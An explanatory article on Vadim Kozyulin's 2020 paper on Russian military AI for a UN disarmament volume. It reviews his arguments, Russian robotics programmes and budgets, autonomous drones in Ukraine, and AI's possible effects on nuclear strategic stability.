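# Vadim Kozyulin's Russian perspective on military AI and arms control (2020)

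## The 2020 volume, its Russian author and the debate they joined

"Militarization of AI" is a discussion paper on military artificial intelligence by Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian arms control specialist who then worked at the PIR Center, a research institute in Moscow. It appears on pages 25 to 32 of *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*, a volume that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and two American institutes, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security and the Stimson Center, published in June 2020. Kozyulin holds that nobody can stop the development of military AI. He expects it to endanger strategic stability, the state of relations in which neither side has a serious incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, even in a crisis. He proposes that states exchange data and give advance notice about unmanned and autonomous weapons, as they already do for some conventional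 forces.

### A workshop in New York

The volume grew out of a two-day workshop at UN headquarters in August 2019. A year earlier, in his disarmament agenda, *Securing Our Common Future*, Secretary-General António Guterres had urged member states to handle new technologies with military uses better and to keep humans in control of weapons. He also wanted companies and civil society to take part in the discussions. Private firms and universities develop most AI, largely for civilian purposes, so UNODA and the two institutes invited people from industry and academia alongside experts from member states. The Swiss government funded the project.

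Melanie Sisson of the Stimson Center wrote up the discussion in *Multistakeholder Perspectives on the Potential Benefits, Risks, and Governance Options*. The participants thought the consequences of military AI for international peace were still largely unclear. They spent some of their effort distinguishing machines that help people decide from machines that act by themselves, since "AI" refers to both. Many of their concerns were about risks other than killer robots, such as errors that go unnoticed because a decision aid is too complex to inspect and its users have come to trust it, data tampering by an adversary, and combat too fast for a commander to follow. They worried more about arms races between states than about lone attackers, because governments in a race spend badly, suspect one another and field systems before testing them properly.

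Participants also saw benefits, including better equipment maintenance, fewer soldiers in dangerous jobs and information that could help spare civilians. Some doubted that existing international law covers every military use of AI, while others did not. They broadly agreed that states would need several approaches at once, including transparency and confidence-building measures, the kind Kozyulin recommends. However, Sisson does not name the speakers or say how many held each view. The "general agreement" she reports is her judgment as rapporteur and does not commit any government.

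An introduction by Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist at the University of New Hampshire, follows the summary and compares the three papers that the organisers had commissioned. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote the American paper, *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Chinese paper is *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), from the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a nongovernmental body in Beijing. Spindel treats Wu Jinhuai as its author, though the title page names only the association. Kozyulin's paper comes last. The headings are "A US Perspective", "A Chinese Perspective" and "A Russian Perspective", and the indefinite article is apt because none of the three is a government paper.

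The dates in the volume can mislead. All three papers are dated July 2019. The cover says August 2019, the month of the workshop, and the UN library's catalogue gives that as the publication date, but UNODA's page for the volume (2020) gives 3 June 2020. Kozyulin evidently kept working on his paper in between. His endnotes cite Russian websites he consulted in October 2019, a translation of the presidential decree on AI from the same month, and OECD research statistics from 2020. His sentence about Russia's national AI strategy can hardly have been in the July draft in its present form. Because of these revisions, it is also unclear whether his proposals shaped the discussion in New York or came partly out of it.

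### Kozyulin and official Moscow

Kozyulin worked in diplomacy and the arms trade before he turned to AI. He graduated in 1990 from MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university, and served in the Soviet and then the Russian Foreign Ministry. He later worked for the newspaper *Moscow News* and represented the Kazakh state arms enterprise Kazspetsexport in Russia. His dissertation was on arms cooperation and regional stability in Central Asia. According to the PIR Center's profile *Kozyulin, Vadim B*, he was on the institute's staff from 1994 to 2021 and was directing its project on emerging technologies and global security when he wrote for the UN volume.

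The volume also introduces him as a professor of the Academy of Military Science, an association of Russian military specialists with about 3,300 members, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chief of General Staff Gerasimov Takes Over Russia's Academy of Military Sciences*. The academy has close ties to the military leadership. MEMRI's *Russian First Deputy Defense Minister Gerasimov* reports that Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, addressed its annual meeting in March 2019 before an audience that included senior defence officials and members of the Presidential Administration. In December 2020, half a year after the UN volume came out, the members elected Gerasimov president of the academy.

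Kozyulin had worked out the core of his argument before he went to New York. On 31 May 2019 he spoke at a Moscow seminar held by the PIR Center and an institute of the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, and attended by people from the ministry and the International Committee of the Red Cross. According to the PIR Center's *Autonomous Systems At The Battlefield* (2019), he sorted the dangers of military AI into three groups: weapons that leave the human out of the decision to attack, damage to strategic stability, and the gradual handover of intelligence, communications and planning to machines. He added that nobody could yet predict how far any of these threats would materialise, a caution that his more sweeping sentences make easy to overlook.

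Kozyulin (2019), *Искусственный интеллект в военной сфере* ("Artificial Intelligence in the Military Sphere"), the Russian-language report that the institute published that November, opens with the same scheme. He calls the process behind the threats "technological dictatorship". States are under pressure to adopt new technologies for military use whether or not this makes anyone safer, he argues, because a state that falls behind may never catch up. AI also shortens the time for decisions. It first collects information, then drafts options for a human to choose from, and eventually the human is what slows the process down. As a sign of where this leads, he cites a recent suggestion in the United States that the country needs an automatic system for nuclear use, like the Soviet-built Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, but one suggestion is weak evidence for a claim about where technology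 must lead.

The report ends with a search for a leader rather than a programme, as Kozyulin sees no forum able to stop the process. He thinks the United States could be that leader but probably will not be, and he wonders about Europe. His model is Jawaharlal Nehru, who called for an end to nuclear tests in 1954, when India had no nuclear weapons and could argue only from its moral standing. A treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water followed nine years later. The UN paper, by contrast, closes with concrete measures. This may be partly because the organisers who commissioned it wanted options for governance, which an appeal to conscience would not have provided.

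After 2021 Kozyulin stayed with the PIR Center as a consultant and took a post at the Diplomatic Academy. In late 2023 the PIR Center listed him as head of a centre at the academy, and its newer page, *Vadim Kozyulin*, lists him as chief researcher. He also sits on an expert council on humanitarian law at the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. He has long-standing foreign contacts and has taken part in the Dartmouth dialogue between Russians and Americans and in an international expert panel on regulating autonomous weapons.

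Kozyulin is an expert close to official circles, but he does not speak for the state. His April 2026 presentation, *Военный искусственный интеллект* ("Military Artificial Intelligence"), shows both the closeness and the independence. He tells his audience that a ban on autonomous weapons is impossible and that the Geneva talks are the best place to discuss them, which suits Russian diplomacy. Yet he also quotes the Foreign Ministry's view that existing law needs no adaptation, and lists as an open question whether the world needs new binding rules. He had gone further in the United Nations volume, writing that "international regulation is clearly needed" and that technological rivalry gives the Russian military a reason to postpone moral considerations, which a ministry spokesman would not have written. Readers can check his descriptions of decrees and budgets against the documents, but his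 forecasts and proposals are his own.

### What Geneva was discussing

In 2019 most public argument about military AI concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. UN documents call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The definition is hard to apply. In his presentation, Kozyulin sets it beside weapons that armies have had for years, such as the S-400 air defence system, cruise missiles and a homing torpedo. He then lists "precursors", among them a South Korean sentry gun and the Israeli Harop, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it hits a target). All of these leave part of the work of finding or following a target to a machine, so a treaty would have to set a limit on how much of that work machines may do.

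The legal standard is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions to spare civilians. They must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage they expect, or use weapons that inflict needless suffering. The campaign group Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would break these rules and leave nobody accountable for the crime. Kozyulin, by contrast, thinks such weapons could follow the law better than people do.

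He makes the case by breaking each rule into tasks. To distinguish a soldier from a civilian, a machine needs a library of images and pattern-recognition software. To judge proportionality it needs, in his table, "the ability to assess military advantage" and enough computing power. Distinguishing soldiers from civilians is at least an engineering problem. His requirement for proportionality restates the difficulty, because weighing a bridge against the people on it requires a value judgement, and he does not explain how a machine would make one. His other evidence is how people have behaved in war, chiefly in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, where investigators confirmed attacks on civilian objects with heavy artillery, rockets and cluster munitions. These attacks are good evidence that people break the law, but weak evidence about whether a machine would follow it.

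States discuss these matters in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its members decided in 2016 to set up a group of governmental experts on LAWS, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019). The group works by consensus, so a single government can hold up a text that all the others accept, and the outcome tends towards what the least willing participant will tolerate.

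That rule mattered in the same month as the New York workshop. In March 2019, Guterres had told the experts that it was time "to deliver", while conceding that some states wanted new law and others preferred political guidelines, according to Scoop's *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned, insists UN*. The experts met again on 20 and 21 August. Reaching Critical Will's *September 2019 E-News* (2019), a campaigners' newsletter, reports that most of the 93 states taking part wanted new measures to keep humans in control of force, but that a handful led by Russia and the United States prevented any meaningful recommendation. That verdict is harsh, since the group did recommend 11 guiding principles for endorsement and agree on a new two-year mandate, according to UNODA's yearbook for 2019. Such principles are not binding, however.

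Kozyulin complained that the Geneva talks were too narrow. He wrote in his Russian report that the public had noticed only one of his three groups of threats, human control over weapons, and this was the one that the CCW discussed. A forum on conventional weapons was poorly placed to handle the problems raised by software that sifts intelligence for a general staff, or by drones that track missile submarines. Researchers had begun to address such problems. In May 2019 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, the first volume of a series on the subject, edited by Boulanin (2019). The UN workshop also extended the discussion to these problems.

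Arms control was in poor shape at the time. The 1987 treaty that had eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles collapsed in August 2019. By June 2020, researchers writing in SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* doubted that the states with the largest nuclear arsenals were still committed to arms control at all.

In such conditions confidence-building measures are appealing. Governments exchange data, announce military activities in advance and receive visits, so that a neighbour who sees troops moving knows it is an exercise and does not prepare for an attack. The best-known example is the Vienna Document, a European agreement under which states share information on their forces and major weapons and give notice of military activities. Such measures require less of a government than a ban does because they do not limit weapons, but they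 still depend on its willingness to report honestly.

Kozyulin's paper begins with Russia's programmes for military robots and the organisations that run them. It then turns to the technologies that could unsettle nuclear deterrence and to the transfer of command, intelligence and surveillance work to AI. After a section on commercial companies in the defence business, Kozyulin discusses Russia's dilemma in an arms race it can barely afford. He then describes what he calls the asymmetric response, in which a weaker state answers a rival's technology with a different and often more destructive weapon. The paper ends with his proposals.

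## What documents, budgets and experts showed about Russian military AI

Russian officers discussed robots before AI. In his paper for the United Nations volume, Kozyulin dates the change to 2017, when the Army-2017 forum held a round table on artificial intelligence and President Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren on 1 September that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world". Kozyulin writes that every Defence Ministry conference since then has covered AI. A national AI strategy followed in October 2019, with plans for a federal AI project costing up to 90 billion roubles ($1.4 billion) over six years. The project is part of a digital economy programme, so its budget is weak evidence about weapons.

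### Plans and institutions

The ministry's military dictionary defines a combat robot as a device with "anthropomorphic (humanlike) behavior" that performs some or all of a person's functions in a combat mission. It has sensors, a control system and actuators. The wording is odd because Kozyulin's simplest combat robots include unmanned tanks and torpedo boats, which don't look or behave much like people. The military sorts these machines into three generations. The first runs on fixed software and remote control and works only in an orderly environment. The second senses its surroundings and adapts to them. The third has an AI-based control system and existed only as laboratory models when Kozyulin was writing.

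Russia's first large programme for military robots failed. In 2000 the ministry adopted a plan to robotise weapons and equipment by 2015, and engineers built and tested experimental ground robots. Full development never began, and the ministry suspended the research. It tried again in September 2015 with a programme for advanced military robotics up to 2025. The General Staff added a plan for using robots until 2030, under which about 30 percent of Russian military equipment was to be remotely controlled by 2025.

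That target concerns remote control, which belongs to the first generation in the ministry's own scheme. It is therefore a poor measure of Russian ambitions in AI, though readers often take it as one. The sourcing is also weak. Kozyulin's endnote cites a September 2018 article in the newspaper *Nasha Versiya*, but he leaves out the complaint in its headline that the ministry is spending money on combat robots without success.

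Kozyulin's account of the institutions is better sourced, since most of it comes from official websites and decrees. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, headed a commission on military robotics. A ministry department known as GUNID ordered the robots and set common engineering procedures. The Main Research and Testing Robotics Centre did much of its work in secret. In December 2015, Putin put the Advanced Research Foundation in charge of a new national robotics centre. The foundation was to supply key elements of the weapons of 2025–2030. At ERA, a research campus, the ministry expected to have twelve "scientific companies" (military units) with about 600 personnel by 2020. More than 80 research and industrial enterprises planned to open laboratories there.

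All this is good evidence that the Russian state took military robotics seriously and had organised itself to buy robots. It doesn't show that the organisation worked, and the failure of the earlier programme is a reason to doubt that it did. Sergey Popov, the head of the testing centre, said in 2017 that the trend was towards robots that were "smart, small, many, and inexpensive". His remark is the most useful in this part of the paper because it turned out to be a better guide to the next war than the 30 percent target.

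### Weapons as their makers described them

Kozyulin relies largely on the manufacturer Kalashnikov for information about the weapons themselves. He quotes its 2017 announcement of a combat module based on neural networks that could "gain targets and make decisions" without an operator. He also describes the company's Soratnik, a ground vehicle with a machine gun and anti-tank missiles that supposedly applies the lessons of earlier missions to new ones. In February 2019 Kalashnikov presented the KUB-BLA, which Kozyulin calls the first Russian loitering munition, and in June it presented the ZALA Lancet. On its media site, the company called the Lancet an intelligent weapon that could find and attack an assigned target by itself.

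These are advertisements, with no mention of trials, error rates, conditions or who assigns the target. They are also hard to reconcile with the ministry's three generations of robots. If robots with AI control existed only in laboratories, either Kalashnikov exaggerated what its module could do or the module was a laboratory model. Kozyulin does not comment on the conflict, and he adds to the confusion by writing that people call such drones "kamikaze" because they detect and attack targets independently. They are called that because they destroy themselves, which a drone under full human control can also do.

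One claim in the paper appears to rest on a misread abbreviation. Kozyulin reports research showing that air and missile defence became twice as effective when it worked with "early warning systems", and presents this as a success of AI. But one of the two institutes involved was the Research Institute of Electronic Warfare, and the article in his endnote is about combining air defence divisions with electronic warfare battalions. "EW" can stand for "early warning" or "electronic warfare". The research was most likely about jamming, which would make it poor evidence about AI.

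### What Russian experts thought

Kozyulin describes the Russian army as "rather reluctant" to bring AI into military affairs. He cites Vasily Burenok, president of the Russian Academy of Missile and Artillery Sciences, who set out his objections in a military magazine in March 2018. Burenok feared design errors, physical damage and hostile software. He thought it almost impossible to write algorithms that would suit every combat scenario, and believed AI should only prepare initial information for a commander's decision.

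Burenok is senior, but he is only one person, and the practice Kozyulin describes had already gone a little further. The National Defence Operations Centre, which opened in Moscow in 2014, has software that monitors open sources, simulates how world events might develop and drafts recommendations automatically. Kozyulin thinks such work may pass to machines without any political or military decision, through a series of technical improvements whose combined effect nobody has approved. This argument is more interesting than Burenok's because it would hold even if every general shared his doubts.

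Kozyulin writes that Russian engineers and arms manufacturers believe the country lost two decades to neglect and underfunding and must work twice as hard to keep up in fields such as drone swarms. He says they treat autonomy as a technical task, while the Russian public pays little attention to human control over weapons and knows little of the debate in Geneva. He cites no survey or interview for any of this, so nobody could check it, but his account deserves some weight because he had spent years among these people.

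Work by foreign analysts supports part of the picture. Anna Nadibaidze, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2022), an American think tank, found that Russians spoke of a need to compete with the United States and China in a global AI race, and that Russia was partly motivated by a wish to catch up. Samuel Bendett and other specialists at CNA, an American research organisation, covered the subject in a newsletter every two weeks before CNA (2021) published a long study of AI in the Russian armed forces. They worked from open Russian-language sources, as Kozyulin did, so their agreement with him supports his account of what Russian officials and officers were saying but does not independently confirm anything the ministry kept secret.

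Russian officers continued to discuss military AI after the invasion of Ukraine. In September 2022, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* translated several articles on AI and autonomy that Russian military journals had published since February. The first article traces how war has changed and forecasts future conflicts. CNA judged that it reflects much of the thinking among Russian military writers.

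### The research budget

Kozyulin writes that Russia, in data it submitted to the UN, put its military research and development spending at 687 million roubles for 2016, or about $11 million. For the United States in 2019 he gives $69.04 billion, more than 6,000 times as much. The Russian figure is not credible, because a country with $11 million for all its military research could hardly have developed the hypersonic missiles he describes two pages earlier.

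The two numbers come from different years and sources. The American one is from an OECD database, but the origin of the Russian one is unclear. Governments report their military spending to the UN voluntarily. Russia's return for fiscal 2015, included in United Nations (2016), lists total spending of 2.9 trillion roubles, with more than a third under "others" and the line for research left blank. The next compilation, United Nations (2017), does not list Russia among the countries that had reported for 2016, though Russia may have sent its figures later.

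Russian budget reports made a better estimate possible. The treasury published one table that listed spending item by item but left out whatever was secret, and another that gave the full total for each broad heading. Subtracting the first from the second gives the secret spending under each heading. Andermo and Kragh (2024), in *Defence Expenditures, Secrecy and State Programmes in the Russian Federal Budget*, used these reports to reconstruct defence spending for 2014 to 2018. They found 471 billion roubles under "applied research in the field of national defence" for 2016, nearly 700 times Kozyulin's figure.

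At the exchange rate implied by SIPRI's figures for Russian military spending, that comes to about $7 billion. But the year was unusual, as the same heading was 319 billion roubles in 2015 and 270 billion in 2017. The fairest comparison is for 2015, when the United States reported $64.1 billion for research to the UN and the Russian heading came to roughly $5.2 billion, a ratio of about 12 to one.

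Even this figure is approximate, because roubles buy more in Russia than the exchange rate suggests and the budget heading may exclude some weapons development that is counted as procurement. But the order of magnitude looks right. The Swedish analyst Johan Engvall, quoted in Europe Diplomatic Magazine, put applied research at 10 percent or more of the defence budget, close to the heading's share in these years.

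Kozyulin had information that could have shown him his figure was wrong. In the same passage he notes that Russia does not publish all its military spending and that secret items made up 3 trillion roubles, or 16.9 percent, of the draft federal budget for 2019. Andermo and Kragh found that about 70 percent of the national defence chapter was secret by 2016, up from 45 percent in 2011. His conclusion that the Pentagon spends far more on research than the Russian ministry still holds after the correction, but the corrected figure no longer suggests that Russia does almost no military research. None of the sums for either country measures spending on AI specifically.

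He also wrote when Russian military spending was falling. He cites drops of 19 percent in 2017 and 3.5 percent in 2018, and describes Russia as needing to keep up with richer rivals on a shrinking budget. The war removed that limit on spending. *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (Cooper, 2026) puts military spending at about 16 trillion roubles in 2025, or 7.5 percent of GDP, compared with SIPRI's figure of 4.2 trillion for 2019. Growth after inflation slowed from 38 percent in 2024 to 6.1 percent in 2025. The United States still spent five times as much in dollars, according to The Insider's *SIPRI report shows Russia's military spending rose to $190 billion in 2025*.

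### Civilian companies

Kozyulin observes that in the United States, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies develop AI and sell it to the military. Russia had little to match them. State institutes accounted for 72 percent of research spending and employed about 80 percent of researchers, he writes, though his source is an article from 2013. His better evidence is the 2016 science strategy, in which the government admits that there is "virtually no transfer of knowledge and technology" between the defence and civilian sectors. At a conference in 2018, Shoigu urged military and civilian scientists to work together, which suggests that they were not yet doing so.

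Kozyulin also warns that when an army uses civilian satellites, transport or design bureaus, these become "justifiable targets" in a war. He is right in principle, since a civilian object loses its protection when its use makes an effective contribution to military action, but his wording is too broad. An attacker would still have to show that a particular satellite made such a contribution, and weigh the harm to everyone else who depends on it.

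The issue has arisen in the war in Ukraine. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that Ukraine's sea drones depend on Starlink, a commercial American satellite network, and that one Russian reconnaissance drone reportedly uses it too. Russian drone units hunt satellite terminals on the ground. Russia also plans its own network of 292 satellites to provide civilian internet access and connect unmanned systems, so Kozyulin's warning would apply to Russia as well.

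### The test in Ukraine

Kateryna Bondar's study is the fullest check on the paper's account of Russian programmes. It draws on Russian policy documents, official statements, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. She found that, despite the plans of 2015, Russian forces were unprepared for the spread of drones when the full-scale invasion began in 2022. They lacked equipment and structured training, and many commanders were slow to adapt.

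Three years before the 2025 deadline, the army was in no condition to put 30 percent of its equipment under remote control. Whether it met the target depends on what counts as equipment. Russia now launches thousands of cheap drones a month, and the share could be very high if each one counts. But the planners of 2015 probably meant tanks, guns and ships, in which case drones made of foam and plywood do not count towards the target.

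The innovation came largely from outside the institutions Kozyulin lists. Bondar describes how civilian engineers and volunteers built drones in garages and tested them at the front, and how the state then paid to mass-produce those that worked. Volunteers also set up drone schools, and in August 2024 the ministry copied the model in its own centre, Rubicon. A separate branch for unmanned systems followed in 2025. Companies that sell to both civilian and military customers have done best with AI because they have more data and more chances to test. This supports Kozyulin's view that the separation between the two sectors was holding Russia back.

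Kronshtadt, a drone maker that depended mainly on defence contracts, shows how far a manufacturer's claims can be from a working weapon. In 2021 it presented a combat aircraft that would direct a swarm of up to ten smaller drones. Bondar found no verifiable evidence that such a swarm had reached the front, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

Lancets reached the front in large numbers, but people make most of the decisions. Usually a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, the crew selects a target, and the station passes coordinates and images to the Lancet. One operator said in an interview that for the final approach he could switch on an AI aid that "takes over and does the job". Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of a Lancet striking a fast sea drone thought a human was steering to the end. The phrase about finding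 an assigned target was therefore roughly true in the sense that a person assigns the target, but it would mislead readers who thought the drone chooses it.

The cheaper Molniya has since overtaken the Lancet in use. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets. A Lancet costs around $50,000, while the first Molniya cost about $300 and the best-equipped version about $5,000. The Molniya uses simple AI to follow a target after the operator has locked on to it. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone keeps following the moving, high-contrast shape in its camera, but it cannot distinguish a tank from a bus.

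The V2U, a drone that Kozyulin could not have known about in 2020, is the strongest candidate for an autonomous weapon in the sense debated in Geneva. Bondar concludes that it is likely fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists found modems in the drones they recovered in June and July 2025, but no means of communication in those from October and November. The drones carried an Nvidia computer and image-recognition software. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked.

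The evidence supports little more than Bondar's "likely". The missing modem is good evidence that no operator intervened in flight, but it does not prove that the drone chose its target, because a drone can fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. The incident in May would be better proof, but it happened before the version without a modem appeared, so an operator could still have been in contact. Both reports come from the Ukrainian side, which has the wreckage but is a party to the war.

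AI has not given Russia a decisive advantage either. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026), Ukraine usually innovates first, while Russia copies and produces at scale. Russia narrowed the gap in 2025 but did not achieve a breakthrough. In AI research more broadly, Russia has given up the race that Putin described to the schoolchildren. Bondar finds that Russian developers adapt American, European and Chinese models with downloadable weights, and that more than half of the AI-related components in recovered Russian drones came from US-based companies.

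Russia's politicians have moved further than its army from Burenok's view that AI should have only a limited role in command. In April 2025 Putin told the commission that oversees the arms industry to prioritise building Russian-made AI into automated command systems, and in June he ordered that the next ten-year armament programme, which is classified, make large-scale use of it. Yet CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026) reports that Russia no longer prioritises a single, comprehensive automated command system. Its forces have turned to software for particular battlefield needs, which is closer to what Burenok was willing to allow.

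## How AI could upset nuclear deterrence: the Russian, American and Chinese papers

Kozyulin takes his definition of strategic stability from a joint statement that the United States and the Soviet Union issued in June 1990. The statement refers to both the opportunity and the incentive for a nuclear first strike. Roughly, a state has the opportunity if it could destroy most of its rival's weapons before the rival fires them, and an incentive if it fears losing its own weapons by waiting. In his paper for the United Nations volume, Kozyulin adds arms race stability, which depends on whether states have reasons to enlarge their strategic arsenals.

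Kozyulin finds the 1990 definition too narrow because it counts only American and Russian forces, and he mentions proposals for "multilateral" and "cross-domain" versions. Pavel Karasev of IMEMO, a research institute in Moscow, writes in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020) that the core of the definition still holds, but he notes that Russia and China adopted a broader idea of "global strategic stability" in 2016. Kozyulin himself makes little use of the wider versions. Nearly all his examples set American technology against Russian nuclear forces, and he never mentions China's arsenal.

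### From technology to incentive

Kozyulin starts with American missile defence, where systems such as the ship-based Aegis can aim and launch interceptors automatically. Russia worries that a first strike would leave it with few missiles and that the interceptors might stop those. It therefore develops weapons that can get past the defences, chiefly hypersonic missiles, and the contest between automated attack and automated defence continues. Kozyulin admits that the Russian military has repeatedly denied that the American system threatens its nuclear forces, but his argument concerns what Moscow fears the system will become.

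Russia's fear of American missile defence is well documented. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, count it among the motives for Russia's nuclear modernisation, along with prestige, parity with the United States and the weakness of Russia's conventional forces. Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, argues that American missile defence prompted Russia's new delivery vehicles, which Washington then used to justify its own nuclear programmes. Neither account depends on AI, though software that links satellites, radars and interceptors would improve the defences and so increase the fear. The fear may also be exaggerated. According to CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, the planned American shield, Golden Dome, will protect selected sites and cannot take away Russia's ability to retaliate.

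AI matters more for submarines. A missile submarine deters because an enemy cannot find it and so cannot destroy it in a first strike. Kozyulin expects fleets of unmanned vessels to spread through the oceans and track submarines, and he names the US Navy's Sea Hunter as the prototype. A government that expected to lose its submarines would have a reason to fire their missiles early. Tracking on this scale depends on autonomy, since no navy could crew that many vessels or have people listen to all their sensors.

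Karasev repeats the argument about submarines but also writes that there was "no serious evidence" that the military uses of AI then under discussion would be as effective as people expected. Jennifer Spindel, who wrote the introduction to the UN volume, thinks the mere belief that AI can find hidden weapons is destabilising, and she could well be right in a crisis. Underwater sensors can also protect submarines. Fakti describes an investigation by German and other media into "Harmony", an Arctic surveillance system meant to guard Russia's nuclear weapons. Russia spent more than ten years buying underwater robots, sonars and cables for it abroad.

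Kozyulin also argues that if AI improves targeting, low-yield nuclear bombs such as the American B61-12 could destroy command posts, communications and the systems that monitor space. Conventional precision weapons might do the same. A country that expected such a strike would have a reason to fire while it could still give the order. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, as Kristensen and colleagues describe it, allows nuclear use if an enemy disables infrastructure that the country's nuclear forces need to respond.

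Kozyulin does not explain what machine learning would add to a bomb that is already precise. Karasev quotes an earlier, 2018 version of the passage, in which Kozyulin wrote that machine learning and autonomy "make it possible" to use nuclear weapons for tactical missions. In the UN paper, Kozyulin made the more defensible claim that they "could" enable such strikes if they improve targeting.

Kozyulin's passage on drone swarms does not discuss nuclear weapons. He writes that cheap drones could map an enemy's defences and destroy the important parts, so the enemy would have to invest in new defences and the arms race would speed up. The war in Ukraine has since shown how drones can threaten nuclear forces too. In Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack Russian strategic bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces, at their bases. Kyrychevskyi, in *Russia's arsenal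 of medium-range ballistic missiles Oreshnik is beginning to look significant*, connects the operation with an estimate that Russia has only 45 Tu-95MS bombers. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine names a massive launch of aircraft, missiles and drones across the Russian border as a possible ground for nuclear use, but Russia did not answer Spiderweb with nuclear weapons. It still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so losing some bombers did not force it to choose between using its arsenal and losing it.

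Finally, Kozyulin discusses unmanned spacecraft such as the American X-37B. Other militaries cannot tell what these craft are for, so they prepare for the worst even if the craft are unarmed. He notes that France reportedly planned to equip its satellites with blinding lasers or machine guns. The problem here comes from secrecy and has little to do with AI.

A Russian spacecraft now causes the most alarm. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, and a Pentagon official spoke of its ability to "fly a nuclear weapon in space". Teknisk Ukeblad's *Tyske medier* (2026) cites a German newspaper report from November that several Western intelligence services expect Russia to launch a satellite carrying a nuclear weapon before the new year. Moscow rejected such reports as "insinuations", according to Tageblatt's *Russland dementiert Berichte über Atomwaffe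 im Weltraum* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the claims, because the public evidence is what intelligence services have told politicians and journalists. If the claims are true, Russia would be breaking the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

### The laggard's reply

Kozyulin's most original argument is that a new weapon rarely has the effect its owner intends, because a rival who feels threatened and cannot match it will look for something more destructive. He calls this response a "loser strategy" and expects many countries to fall behind in military AI. He seems to have his own country in mind, since Russia's research budget lags far behind America's and both his examples are Russian.

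Skif is a nuclear ballistic missile designed to wait on the seabed for a signal to launch. Kozyulin writes that Viktor Bondarev, who chaired the defence committee of Russia's upper house of parliament, confirmed its deployment in November 2017. Later reports make the deployment doubtful. In May 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR published an investigation based on satellite images, Russian scientific databases and conversations with officers and experts. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s secret “Skythen” project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* reports that intelligence services have been watching the *Zvezdochka*, a 96-metre ship with heavy cranes, in connection with the project. RBC-Ukraine adds that the first tests took place several years ago and that the missile containers can lie several hundred metres down. Ukrinform's *Russia reportedly developing secret project to deploy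 nuclear missiles on seabed* more cautiously describes a project that Russia "may be pursuing".

All three outlets retell the same investigation, so they count as one source. But if Western services were still trying to find out in 2026 what the project was, Bondarev's statement is poor evidence that the missile was in service in 2017. Kozyulin also calls the missile the SS-N-23, NATO's designation for a family of Russian submarine missiles. Skif is reportedly a modified member of that family, which may explain the mix-up. Kozyulin does not mention that the 1971 Seabed Treaty forbids nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone.

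The evidence for Poseidon is much better. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to cross an ocean and destroy ports and coastal cities. Kozyulin puts its warhead at up to 100 megatons. In October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run for a time. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, reports that the *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines designed to carry Poseidon, put to sea on 17 August 2026. The navy had expected it to be in service in 2020. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, Russian specialists quoted by the newspaper *Izvestia* expect the first Poseidons to go on combat duty before 2030.

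These dates are evidence against AI as the cause. Work on the *Khabarovsk* began in July 2014, three years before the Russian military, by Kozyulin's account, started using the term "artificial intelligence". The idea of a giant nuclear torpedo dates from the 1950s. The Russian commentator Sergei Marzhetsky, quoted by www1.ru (2025), presents Skif as an answer to Golden Dome. The two weapons are good evidence that Russia answers American missile defence with something different and frightening, but they support the forecast about AI only by analogy. Autonomy is part of Russia's response rather than its cause, since a drone that crosses an ocean at great depth has to navigate by itself.

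Whether such weapons are destabilising is also debatable. Nilsen describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon, for use after the first exchange of warheads. If Russia can be sure of retaliating, the United States gains nothing by striking first, and Russia has less reason to hurry in a crisis. Poseidon might even improve stability by the 1990 definition. Stefanovich similarly argues that Russia's hypersonic missiles have so far been more stabilising than not. These weapons instead harm arms race stability, because each new one gives the other side a reason to build more. Kozyulin introduces both kinds of stability but does not separate them when he discusses asymmetric weapons, so he makes the danger look simpler than it is.

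### What worried the American and Chinese writers

Most of Kozyulin's scenarios assume that military AI will work. Interceptors hit their targets, drones find submarines, and the side without such weapons panics. Paul Scharre, who wrote the American paper, worries more about AI failing.

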